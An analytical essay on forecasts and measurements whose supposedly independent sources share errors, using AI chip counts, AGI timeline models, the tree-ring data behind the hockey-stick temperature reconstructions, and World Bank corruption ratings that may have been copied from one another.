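| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million, from data-centre evidence | 1.4 million, from Amazon | 79% too high |
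| Amazon's Trainium2 chips, end of 2025 | 1.38 million, from a foundry-based forecast | 1.4 million, from Amazon | 2% too low |
| CoreWeave's working chips, end of 2025 | 781,000 H100-equivalents, from disclosures and the sales mix | 734,000, from power capacity alone | 6% higher |

Nvidia's own counts are the most important check because they cover so many chips. The Hopper result is weaker evidence than the Blackwell one because Epoch AI used Nvidia's count to help set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. The Blackwell error of 15% is small given that Epoch's intervals typically extend about 1.5-fold either way. Both figures in each comparison are based on Nvidia's data, so the comparisons test Epoch's prices and its split between chip models rather than Nvidia's reporting.

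The Amazon estimate shows the main weakness of satellite evidence. Epoch used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which is consistent with Amazon's total of 1.4 million. The error came from guessing how many chips were elsewhere. Even a later version of the calculation, which assumed that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips, gave a total of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

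The foundry-based figure was much more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2024 was about a quarter of the 2025 level, which brings the two-year total to about 1.38 million. The accuracy was probably due in part to luck, because the forecast was nearly a year old by the end of 2025 and chips take time to get from the foundry to a data centre.

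CoreWeave's disclosures can be used to check the conversion from power to chips. They imply 1,472 watts of computing equipment per Hopper chip, close to the 1,454 watts Epoch AI got from server specifications. Epoch also calculated that CoreWeave should have earned about $4.9 billion from its chips in 2025, and its actual revenue was $5.1 billion. These checks support the estimate for CoreWeave, but the company owns only about 850,000 H100-equivalents, including chips waiting for installation. xAI's two main sites have about 550,000, or 3% of Nvidia's estimated sales since 2022.

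Physical evidence is much better at confirming that particular clusters exist than at measuring the world's total. Revenue has an advantage in measuring the total because it includes chips that nobody can locate. For example, Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025. Foundry output could also cover the whole industry, and it doesn't depend on Nvidia's prices. But since nearly every leading chip comes from TSMC, a mistake about its capacity could affect the estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD at once.

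## AGI timeline forecasts that share inputs

Forecasts of AGI combine many of the indicators described so far, including training compute, time horizons, the ECI and revenue. They don't all predict the same thing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Other forecasters use narrower or broader milestones:

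- automated coder: an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI
- superhuman AI researcher: the same, but for all the company's researchers
- top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
- high-level machine intelligence: machines that outperform people at every task
- full automation of labour: machines that could take over every occupation
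- transformative AI: AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did

### RAND's claim and its caveats

Sarma and colleagues found that expected dates had moved earlier in expert surveys, on prediction markets and in models based on compute, and wrote that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Compute-based models that once gave 2040 give about 2030 with newer data.

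Elsewhere in the review, though, Sarma and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the methods are independent. The companies that invest most in AI often predict the earliest dates, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. A company that doubted those dates could still spend heavily for fear of falling behind a competitor. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, which "can lead to correlated errors".

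The review also cites an "independent European policy assessment" of "the same evidence", which found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. Different people wrote that assessment, but RAND published it too, and any mistakes in the evidence would affect both documents.

Sarma and colleagues rate both capital investment and the shift in timelines as highly robust signals, and say the ratings reflect consistency and independence. For the shift in timelines, they cite the 2023 survey, Metaculus and the review by 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours review summarizes other people's forecasts, so it shouldn't count as a third piece of evidence. They rate predictions of specific years as low in robustness, which seems right.

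### Where the models get their inputs

Many of the best-known models build on one another:

| Forecast | Central date | Main inputs from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | 2050, transformative AI | Estimates of the brain's computing power |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | 2040, AGI | Cotra's method for estimating the compute AGI needs |
| Epoch's Direct Approach, 2023 | 2033, transformative AI | A DeepMind scaling law, plus earlier estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress |
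| AI 2027, April 2025 | 2027 to 2028, superhuman coder | METR's time horizon, with Epoch's work cited in the takeoff forecast |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 2032, superhuman coder | METR's time horizon and a rate of software progress from the ECI |

Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and projected when developers would have that much. Cotra's report predates Epoch's model database and METR's time horizon, so it used neither. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch whose forecast is 2034, set their compute requirements the same way. Davidson's main addition was a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If the comparison with the brain is misleading, all three models have the wrong requirement.

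Epoch's Direct Approach estimates, without comparisons to the brain, how much compute a language model would need to write scientific papers that readers couldn't tell from a human scientist's. It uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula from DeepMind that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that the baseline for algorithmic progress, about 2.5-fold a year, came from earlier research on computer vision. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the Direct Approach, had also co-written that research and the hardware projections.

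The Chinchilla law is also a possible source of shared error. When Epoch's researchers tried to replicate it, they found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data, and correcting them moved the Direct Approach's forecast earlier. Any other forecast that used the published formula would need the same check, whatever its other assumptions.

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. One of its supporting models extrapolated METR's time horizon to a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. The group's later AI Futures Model also uses the time horizon to set how capable AI must become to reach its milestone. Lifland told Epoch AI that the group used Epoch's ECI to estimate the recent rate of software progress for its forthcoming model.

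The forecasts are also linked through people and funders. As of January 2026, Cotra and Davidson sat on Epoch's board. Coefficient Giving published both of their models under its old name, Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who works there, said that the funder's new timelines analysis often took parameter values from Epoch's reports. None of this is improper, and forecasters can be expected to use the best available data, but a new forecast from this group shouldn't be treated as independent of the earlier ones.

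### How one revision moved two forecasts

When a shared source changes, the forecasts that use it can move together. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons included METR's new version of the time horizon, which had a faster trend, and results for three new models.

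Both forecasters had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. If AI needed ten more doublings to reach the milestone, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months would bring the date forward by 15 months.

Part of the change came from new models that could do longer tasks, which affected both forecasts. Another part came from METR changing its set of tasks, which made no model more capable. The update doesn't separate these two effects, and Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. Still, two people moving their forecasts by about the same amount in the same quarter is little more evidence than one person doing so.

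### Three methods inside one model

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate what an automated coder would require, using the time horizon, AI developers' revenue, and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo said he was struck that all three "gave basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident.

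The three methods use different evidence, such as a company's revenue and its programmers' speed, and could easily have produced different dates. But each method only estimates the level of capability required, and the same forecasting model then predicts when AI will reach it. Suppose all three methods estimate that an automated coder must score 30 ECI points above today's best AI model. At the current rate of 15 points a year, AI would reach that score in two years. If growth slowed to 12 points a year, it would take two and a half years, and all three forecasts would be six months too early.

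A mistake in the ECI's scale would probably matter less than a mistake in the shared assumptions about future compute and research. The model fits revenue to the index and then extrapolates both, so an error that made every gap between scores 20% too large would mostly cancel out.

The methods also share the forecasters' judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied that the extra speed from AI (uplift minus one) was doubling about every 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually capable model. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster. The update acknowledges that its authors might have been unconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their views. They tried to choose parameters before seeing results, but Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing parameters for uplift.

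Borrowed formulas can create dependence too. A July note by METR (2026) estimated how much faster researchers work with AI, using a standard economic formula that it called similar to the AI Futures Project's:

U = M^β

In the formula U = M^β, U is the factor by which research output rises, M is the factor by which the amount of code produced rises, and β is the share of time that researchers spend coding. If AI lets researchers produce eight times as much code and they spend half their time coding, the formula gives a 2.8-fold gain in research output. But if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the gain is only 1.8-fold. Two groups that use the formula could therefore agree on a figure that is too high, even if they surveyed different people.

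### One report and six forecasts

METR's November report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was the biggest single reason for the new forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

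They supported this with six methods:

| Method | Main evidence or assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research judgement | Recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate labour uplift | Self-reported speedups | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate automation of research tasks | Figures from Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate uplift per ECI point | ECI, with or without self-reported speedups | July or December 2027 |
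| Davidson's toy model | AI can keep accelerating through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | METR's report on Anthropic | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but they are much weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be. The last method depends on METR's report, and the method based on automated tasks depends on Anthropic's figures. Two others use self-reported speedups, and the group's August estimates of uplift had relied on surveys of Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic is unusual, or its employees overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates would be too early at once.

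Lifland and colleagues say self-reports may be too optimistic. They also point out that most of the simple methods leave out how automation speeds up further progress, which would make their dates too late. These errors could partly offset each other, but the closeness of the dates doesn't show whether they do.

### How surveys and markets become dependent

Survey respondents and market traders don't need a shared formula to make the same mistake. They only need to read the same charts. Suppose each person's forecast gives a weight w to the date implied by public charts and 1 − w to their own judgement. If the charts have an error c and the person's judgement has an error eᵢ, the forecast's error is

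wc + (1 − w)eᵢ

If these errors are independent and equally large on average, the correlation between two people's forecast errors is

ρ = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²)

With a weight of 30% on the charts, ρ is 0.16, and no survey is as informative as more than about 6.4 independent respondents, even if it has thousands. The limit falls to 2 at a weight of 50% and rises to 82 at 10%, so a small weight on the charts does limited harm.

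Nobody seems to have measured w, but there is some indirect evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey that asked a panel to forecast both AGI timelines and near-term progress on METR's time horizon. Panellists therefore saw METR's measure, though this doesn't show that it changed their AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets often move to earlier dates soon after a major model release, so traders respond to the same public news.

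Forecasters also describe their views by comparison with each other's. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, they decided they were close to Lifland on two of the milestones, and said their views weren't very stable.

The best evidence of correlated errors comes from forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all underestimated it, as had Todd. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Averaging the first three groups' forecasts would have left much of the error.

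If progress surprises everyone, forecasters will err in the same direction even when they have never seen each other's sources, so the shared error doesn't prove that they had all relied on the same charts. The forecast dates were also too late, so shared information doesn't necessarily lead people to overestimate the pace of AI progress.

The wording of a survey question is another source of shared error. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for full automation of labour. The milestones differ, but probably not enough to justify a 69-year gap. Everyone who answers a question sees the same wording, so adding respondents doesn't remove its effect. Such a large gap also suggests that many respondents weren't simply reading a date off a public trend.

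### Should forecasters move together?

Forecasters can reasonably reply that they should all respond to the same evidence when it is good, because doing so makes their forecasts more accurate. If METR publishes a careful measurement showing faster progress, a forecaster who ignores it to stay independent will have a worse forecast.

Forecasters who share inputs still disagree a lot. After the April update, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were two years apart, although they used the same model and the same METR data. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance by early 2027. That post thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion, so talking to other forecasters doesn't necessarily lead to agreement.

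Changes in method can affect a forecast more than changes in data. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder three to five years later than its AI 2027 model had. Most of the difference came from modelling the automation of research differently, and some came from fixing a bug. The METR data were an important shared input, but forecasts that used them could still differ considerably.

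This reply is a strong argument against the idea that all timelines are copies of a single forecast, but it is a weaker defence of their average, because Kokotajlo and Lifland could remain two years apart and both be five years too early.

### Agreement on direction is not agreement on a date

Recent forecasts still cover a very wide range:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central forecast |
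|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if this century |
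| Experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |
| AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement between these forecasts. Metaculus needs checkable criteria, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes its milestone easier to reach than many other versions of AGI. Timing also explains some of it, since the panel answered months before METR's November report. But TED-AI and the panel's milestone are both very demanding, and a median of 2028 is hard to reconcile with a median of 2050. The experts and the AI Futures Project probably disagree about what will happen as well as about definitions.

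The direction of change is more reliable than any of the dates, because subtracting an old date from a new one removes any constant error, such as the effect of a survey's wording. Sarma and colleagues also mention an older finding, from limited data, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked. That tendency would make the dates move later over time, so it can't explain why they have moved earlier.

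Subtracting an earlier forecast from a later one doesn't remove errors in the news that caused the change. If a popular chart exaggerates recent progress, it could make forecasts from surveys, markets and models all move earlier. The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is fairly good separate evidence, because METR didn't publish its time horizon measurements until 2025. The more recent shifts on Metaculus and at the AI Futures Project are harder to separate, since both forecasts now respond to many of the same results.

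Forecasts sometimes move later as well as earlier. Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, before the 2026 updates moved the group's forecasts earlier again. Over several years, forecasts have clearly moved earlier, and the progress that Todd checked suggests this was justified. That makes it more likely that the old dates were too late, but it gives much less reason to choose 2027 over 2033, or 2033 over 2047.

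## Temperature reconstructions that reused the same proxies

Most AGI forecasts can't be checked against the outcome yet, so it is hard to tell how much their shared inputs matter. Climate scientists had a similar problem in the 2000s. About a dozen estimates of past temperatures seemed to confirm that late twentieth-century warmth was unusual, but many of them used the same tree-ring data. Researchers could remove the disputed data and check whether the conclusion still held.

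### How tree rings become temperatures

Reliable thermometer records cover only about the last 150 years. For earlier periods, scientists use proxies, which are natural or written records that vary with temperature:

- Tree rings: in cold places, trees tend to grow wider and denser rings in warm summers. Ring width also depends on a tree's age, so researchers remove the effect of age first, which can accidentally remove slow changes in climate too.
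- Corals: the chemistry of each growth band depends on the temperature of the sea, and partly on its salinity. Few coral records are longer than a few centuries.
- Ice cores: water molecules with heavier isotopes condense faster as the air cools, so the mix of isotopes in a layer of ice indicates the temperature when the snow formed.

None of these measurements is in degrees, so researchers calibrate them against thermometers for the years when they have both. One simple method averages many proxies and rescales the result:

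T = T̄ + (s_T/s_P)(P − P̄)

Here T is the estimated temperature for a year and P is the average of the proxies. T̄ and P̄ are their means over the calibration period, and s_T and s_P are their standard deviations. The formula assumes that the proxies responded to temperature in the same way centuries ago as they do now. *The Last 2,000 Years*, part of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment, warns that published error ranges are probably too narrow, because they usually reflect only the errors visible during calibration.

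Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the best-known reconstruction in 1998 and 1999. It showed slow cooling over most of the past millennium and then a steep rise, and became known as the "hockey stick". The three researchers concluded that the Northern Hemisphere was warmer in the late twentieth century than at any other time in at least 1,000 years. In 2007, the IPCC listed twelve reconstructions, ten of which used tree rings.

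### How much the reconstructions overlapped

In July 2006, the statisticians Wegman, Scott and Said reported to a committee of the US Congress on the hockey stick and its critics. Their *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction*, usually called the Wegman report, charted the proxies that appeared more than once in twelve major papers. The statisticians found it "not surprising that the papers would obtain similar results" and argued that the papers could not count as independent verification.

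Juckes, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Millennial temperature reconstruction intercomparison and evaluation*, provide a more detailed count. They listed the proxy series reaching back to the year 1000 in five reconstructions, by teams led by Jones, Mann, Esper, Moberg and Hegerl. Only three of the 33 series appear under the same name in more than one reconstruction, which makes the overlap look small. But several series with different names came from the same trees:

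| Reconstruction | Long series | Sites shared with other reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 1998 | 4 | Torneträsk, Polar Urals |
| Mann, 1999 | 12 | Torneträsk, Polar Urals |
| Esper, 2002 | 5 | Torneträsk, Polar Urals, Taymir |
| Moberg, 2005 | 9 | Torneträsk, Taymir |
| Hegerl, 2007 | 6 | Taymir |

Four of the five reconstructions use data from trees at Torneträsk, in northern Sweden, although two of the teams called the series "Fennoscandia". The other two sites are in Russia. Someone comparing only the series names would miss most of the overlap.

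A rough calculation shows how much the overlap could matter. Suppose each reconstruction is a simple average of its long series, all the series are equally noisy, and series from the same trees have the same errors. The correlation between the errors of two reconstructions is then

ρ = m/√(n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of series and m is the number they share. For the Jones and Esper reconstructions, this is 2/√(4 × 5), or 0.45. The average over all ten pairs is 0.19, which makes the five reconstructions worth about 2.9 independent ones. The real figure could be higher for recent centuries, when the teams had more data to choose from. It could also be lower, because the reconstructions may share other errors, such as any that affect tree rings in general.

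### The bristlecone pines

The most disputed series came from bristlecone pines, very long-lived trees in the mountains of the western United States, and the closely related foxtail pines. Stephen McIntyre and the economist Ross McKitrick were the hockey stick's main critics. Their *Presentation to the National Academy of Sciences Expert Panel* (2006) and *NAS Panel #2* (2006), from McIntyre's blog Climate Audit, together name nine later studies that used these trees.

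Many bristlecones grew faster over the last century or so, and some researchers attributed this to extra carbon dioxide in the air, which can fertilise plants. If they were right, the rings would exaggerate recent warming in every study that used them. The IPCC replied that Mann's team had adjusted its data to reduce this effect, and that there was no evidence of this problem in any reconstruction it assessed.

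Mann's method also gave these trees a lot of weight. His team used principal component analysis, which summarises many series by finding the patterns that explain most of their variation. But they measured each series from its twentieth-century average instead of its average over the whole period, which favoured any series with a strong recent trend. Wegman and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing one series with a distinctive shape into 69 series of random noise. Mann's method picked out that shape, while the standard method did not.

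The effect on the actual reconstruction was much smaller, about 0.05°C according to a reanalysis cited by the IPCC. But according to McIntyre and McKitrick, the researchers who did that reanalysis got substantially different results when they left out the bristlecones. The choice of data therefore seems to have mattered more than the statistical mistake.

### What the National Research Council concluded

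Congress also received a second assessment in 2006, from a committee of scientists and statisticians. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) was more favourable to Mann's main conclusion, but gave very different levels of confidence to different claims:

| Claim | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| The last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years | High confidence |
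| They were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 1,000 years, in the Northern Hemisphere | Plausible |
| The 1990s were the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in at least 1,000 years | Even less confidence |
| Any statement about average hemispheric or global temperature before about 900 | Very little confidence |

The committee was cautious about earlier centuries mainly because few precisely dated proxies were available. This shortage also helps explain why researchers reused the same ones. Mann's team started with 415 proxy indicators, but according to Juckes and colleagues, only 22 independent series went back to 1400 and only 12 to 1000. Teams studying the Middle Ages had little choice but to use many of the same trees, so their reconstructions shared the most data in the centuries with the weakest evidence.

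According to Climate Audit, the committee also advised against using strip-bark samples, which come from trees that have lost most of their bark. Many of the disputed bristlecone samples were strip-bark.

Gerald North, who chaired the National Research Council committee, and Edward Wegman testified at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Questions Surrounding the 'Hockey Stick' Temperature Studies* (2006). They agreed about some of the statistical problems. But Wegman said that Mann's analysis could not support the claims about the 1990s and 1998, while North emphasised that later evidence had supported the broader conclusion. Both could be right, since the broader conclusion could be correct even if Mann's analysis was flawed.

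### The dispute over the Wegman report

The Wegman report soon drew criticism too. RealClimate (2006), a blog that Mann helped to run, reported that the physicist David Ritson had found apparent problems in the report's calculations and could not get an explanation from its authors. Mashey (2010), in *Strange Scholarship in the Wegman Report*, argued that the report was not the impartial, expert work its sponsors had promised, and that a congressional staffer had supplied much of the source material. SourceWatch's hostile account, *Wegman Report*, accuses the report's authors of copying from textbooks and Wikipedia.

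In their report, Wegman and colleagues confirmed McIntyre and McKitrick's results by running McIntyre's code, with his help. This was a useful check that the code produced the published results, but not an independent replication.

The Wegman Report's argument about social connections was weaker than its argument about proxies. The report found that Michael Mann had written papers with all 42 other researchers in a network, but it had built the network from his co-authors, which guaranteed that result. Working together might make researchers more likely to share data or assumptions, but it doesn't show that they made the same mistakes.

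None of these criticisms undermines the finding that the reconstructions overlapped. Juckes and colleagues, including Esper, Moberg and Hegerl, who had made some of the reconstructions, agreed with the critics on this point. They wrote that the errors in most of the reconstructions they reviewed were "not statistically independent".

### Leaving out the disputed series

Data shared by several studies aren't necessarily wrong. The decisive test was to repeat the analysis without the disputed series.

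McIntyre and McKitrick tested a reconstruction by Crowley and Lowery, which used 15 proxy records, by removing two bristlecone series and a disputed ice core from Dunde, in China. They concluded that the comparison between medieval and modern temperatures was not robust. This shows that the result depended on those three records, but not which version was right, because removing the records with the strongest recent rise would make modern warmth look less unusual even if those records were accurate.

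Juckes and colleagues addressed the double counting by combining 13 series from the different collections and leaving out duplicates from the same sites. In their reconstruction, the highest temperature before the industrial era was 0.25°C above the 1866 to 1970 average, with a standard error of 0.14°C. Thermometer readings for 1998 and 2005 were more than four standard errors above that peak. This standard error is more informative than the scatter between reconstructions because it comes from comparing the combined series with thermometer readings, and so includes errors that the proxies shared during the calibration period. It can't include errors that affected only earlier centuries. The 13 series included two from foxtail pines in California, so the study didn't settle the dispute about those trees.

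Mann, Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008). Following the National Research Council's suggestions, they collected many more proxies and reconstructed temperatures with and without tree rings. The reconstructions without tree rings excluded the bristlecones as well as the trees from Torneträsk, the Polar Urals and Taymir.

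Even without tree rings, recent warmth in the Northern Hemisphere appeared unusual for at least the past 1,300 years, so the main result didn't depend on the bristlecones alone. Mann and colleagues needed tree rings to extend the conclusion to at least 1,700 years, and they did so only with strong caveats.

The version without tree rings relied more heavily on each remaining long series, and several of these came from a Finnish lake where human activity had disturbed the recent sediment. When Mann's group later removed the questionable series as well as the tree rings, the reconstruction passed its usual statistical test only back to about 1500. Either kind of data could be left out alone, but leaving out both made the comparison with medieval temperatures much less certain.

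Researchers also kept using the disputed trees. PAGES 2k, an international project on the climate of the past 2,000 years, published a North American collection in 2013 that included 20 strip-bark series from Mann's 1998 study, according to Climate Audit's *PAGES2K* (2018). The average of those 20 had a hockey-stick shape, while the average of the other 126 tree-ring series did not. This is a reason to be careful with the 20, but it doesn't prove them wrong. McIntyre and McKitrick had found that the trees in Mann's North American network mostly followed rainfall more closely than temperature, and such trees wouldn't be expected to show warming.

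### Seven methods and one collection

In 2019, the PAGES 2k Consortium published reconstructions of global temperature over the past 2,000 years, applying seven statistical methods to the same collection of proxies. The methods agreed well on how temperatures rose and fell over periods of several decades, and on the unusual speed of warming in the late twentieth century.

This agreement is still useful because the choice of method can greatly affect the result. Juckes and colleagues cite research in which different ways of calibrating proxies changed the estimated size of past temperature variations by about 0.5°C. They also cite a test in which 64 versions of one statistical technique produced a wide variety of reconstructions from the same data. Agreement among seven methods makes it less likely that the result comes from one team's choice of statistics.

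Using different methods can't correct an error in the proxies they share. If the results of seven methods all inherit the same error of 0.15°C from the proxies and each adds an independent error of 0.10°C, their average has a standard error of 0.155°C, but an estimate based only on the scatter between them would be 0.04°C. New proxies with different errors would improve the average much more than an eighth method.

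Borehole temperatures and glacier records come closer to being independent data. Changes in surface temperature travel slowly down into the ground, so scientists can estimate past temperatures by measuring the temperature at different depths in boreholes. The advance and retreat of glaciers can also be used to estimate past temperatures. Both methods rely on physical models instead of the usual calibration against thermometers. Juckes and colleagues describe a reconstruction based on 453 boreholes in the Northern Hemisphere as completely independent of the others. In that reconstruction, the sixteenth century was about 0.5°C colder than the average for 1900 to 1960.

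The glacier reconstruction used 169 records of glacier length and also showed warming after the mid-nineteenth century. Both methods have errors, but there is no obvious reason for these to match the errors in tree rings. The borehole study assumed that temperatures were constant before 1500, and the IPCC notes that heavy precipitation, rather than cold, made some Alpine glaciers advance between 1760 and 1830.

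### What the overlap weakened

The borehole records go back only to 1500 and the glacier records to about 1600. They support the claim that recent warmth was unusual over roughly the last 400 years, the same period for which the National Research Council had high confidence. They can't show whether the late twentieth century was warmer than the Middle Ages.

The overlap most weakened the medieval comparison. The dozen reconstructions were not independent confirmations of it, and their agreement was little evidence against errors in the tree data they shared. The comparison still had some support, and the IPCC judged in 2007 that the twentieth century was likely the warmest in at least 1,300 years. But the IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of more than 66%, which leaves much more room for error than agreement among twelve reconstructions might suggest.

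The overlap had no effect on the evidence that the world warmed during the twentieth century, which comes from thermometers. It also had little effect on the case that people are causing climate change. The National Research Council noted that reconstructions of earlier temperatures are one of several lines of evidence for this, and not the main one.

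## Corruption ratings that may have copied one another

Corruption ratings are much harder to trace to their sources than temperature reconstructions. Climate researchers could look up which trees each reconstruction used, but analysts at rating agencies rarely say which news reports or rival ratings they read before rating a country. The World Bank combines many such ratings in its Worldwide Governance Indicators, and economists have argued for two decades about how independent the ratings are.

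The indicators score more than 200 countries and territories on six aspects of government, including control of corruption. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, report that a US aid agency uses them to help decide which countries qualify for its programmes, and that credit rating agencies use them to judge whether governments will repay their debts.

### How the World Bank combines the ratings

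According to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2010), the indicators had 31 sources in 2010. Nine were surveys of firms or households, and the other 22 were expert ratings from companies, non-governmental organisations and public bodies. The surveys supplied only about 20% of the data points because surveys are expensive and usually cover fewer countries.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the World Bank's statistical model treats each source as a noisy measure of something nobody can observe directly. A country's rating from source k is

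y = α + β(g + ε)

Here g is the country's true level of governance, ε is the source's error, and α and β convert the source's units into a common scale. Across countries, g has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so nearly all scores fall between −2.5 and 2.5. The country's score is a weighted average of its converted ratings, and the weight of source k is

w_k = (1/σ_k²)/(1 + Σ 1/σ_j²)

where σ_k² is the variance of that source's error and the sum covers every source that rates the country. The inverse of the variance, 1/σ_k², is the source's precision. The standard error of the score is

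SE = 1/√(1 + Σ 1/σ_j²)

and the published margin of error is 1.64 standard errors either way, which gives a 90% interval.

Suppose three sources rate a country, with error variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their precisions are 4, 2 and 1, so the denominator is 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The weights add up to 0.875 instead of 1, which pulls the score slightly towards the world average. The standard error is 1/√8, or 0.35, and the margin is ±0.58.

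Both formulas assume that the sources' errors are independent. Kaufmann, Kraay and Zoido-Lobatón, who first published the indicators, warned that the standard errors were large even after combining many sources. If the sources share errors, the true uncertainty is even larger.

### Knack's evidence

In *Measuring Corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia* (2006), World Bank economist Stephen Knack argued that many of the sources were clearly not independent. He wrote that expert raters often consult one another's ratings and sometimes adjust their own ratings if those look like outliers. Even raters who never do this may read the same publications. The World Bank's staff also rate countries, and often adjusted their ratings to fit other experts' assessments and surveys of firms. The governance indicators then used the staff ratings as one more source.

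The most striking example is the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial product that publishes corruption ratings every month. It normally changed very few of them. In October 2001, it changed only Switzerland's, by half a point. In November, it lowered 47 ratings and raised 10 (a footnote gives the number lowered as 43). These changes raised the ratings' correlation with that year's Corruption Perceptions Index, published by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, from 0.72 to 0.91. Knack asked the publisher for an explanation several times and got no answer.

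Copying seems likely, because fresh research on dozens of countries could hardly have produced that result in a single month. But the correlation later drifted down to 0.79, which suggests one big adjustment rather than regular copying. Knack considered the direct effect on the World Bank's indicators relatively minor, because they used many other sources. The case matters more because it suggests that other raters might copy in ways that are harder to detect.

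Knack's evidence about the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), another commercial rater, is weaker. The EIU's corruption ratings matched earlier results from the World Economic Forum's survey of executives more closely than current ones. Knack thought the simplest explanation was that the EIU used the latest published survey when setting its ratings. Its analysts might instead have been slower than the executives to notice the same events.

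Surveys can overlap too. Iceland's score in the 2002 Corruption Perceptions Index had six sources, but they came from only two organisations. The World Economic Forum and IMD, a business school, each supplied surveys for 2000, 2001 and 2002. Both try to survey executives with international experience, so in a country as small as Iceland they probably asked many of the same people. The World Bank avoided part of this problem by using only the latest year of each survey.

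Knack also found that four expert ratings of countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia became more alike. Their average correlation rose from 0.78 in 2002 to 0.85 in 2005. Copying could explain this, but Knack thought raters had probably reduced measurement error by correcting earlier mistakes.

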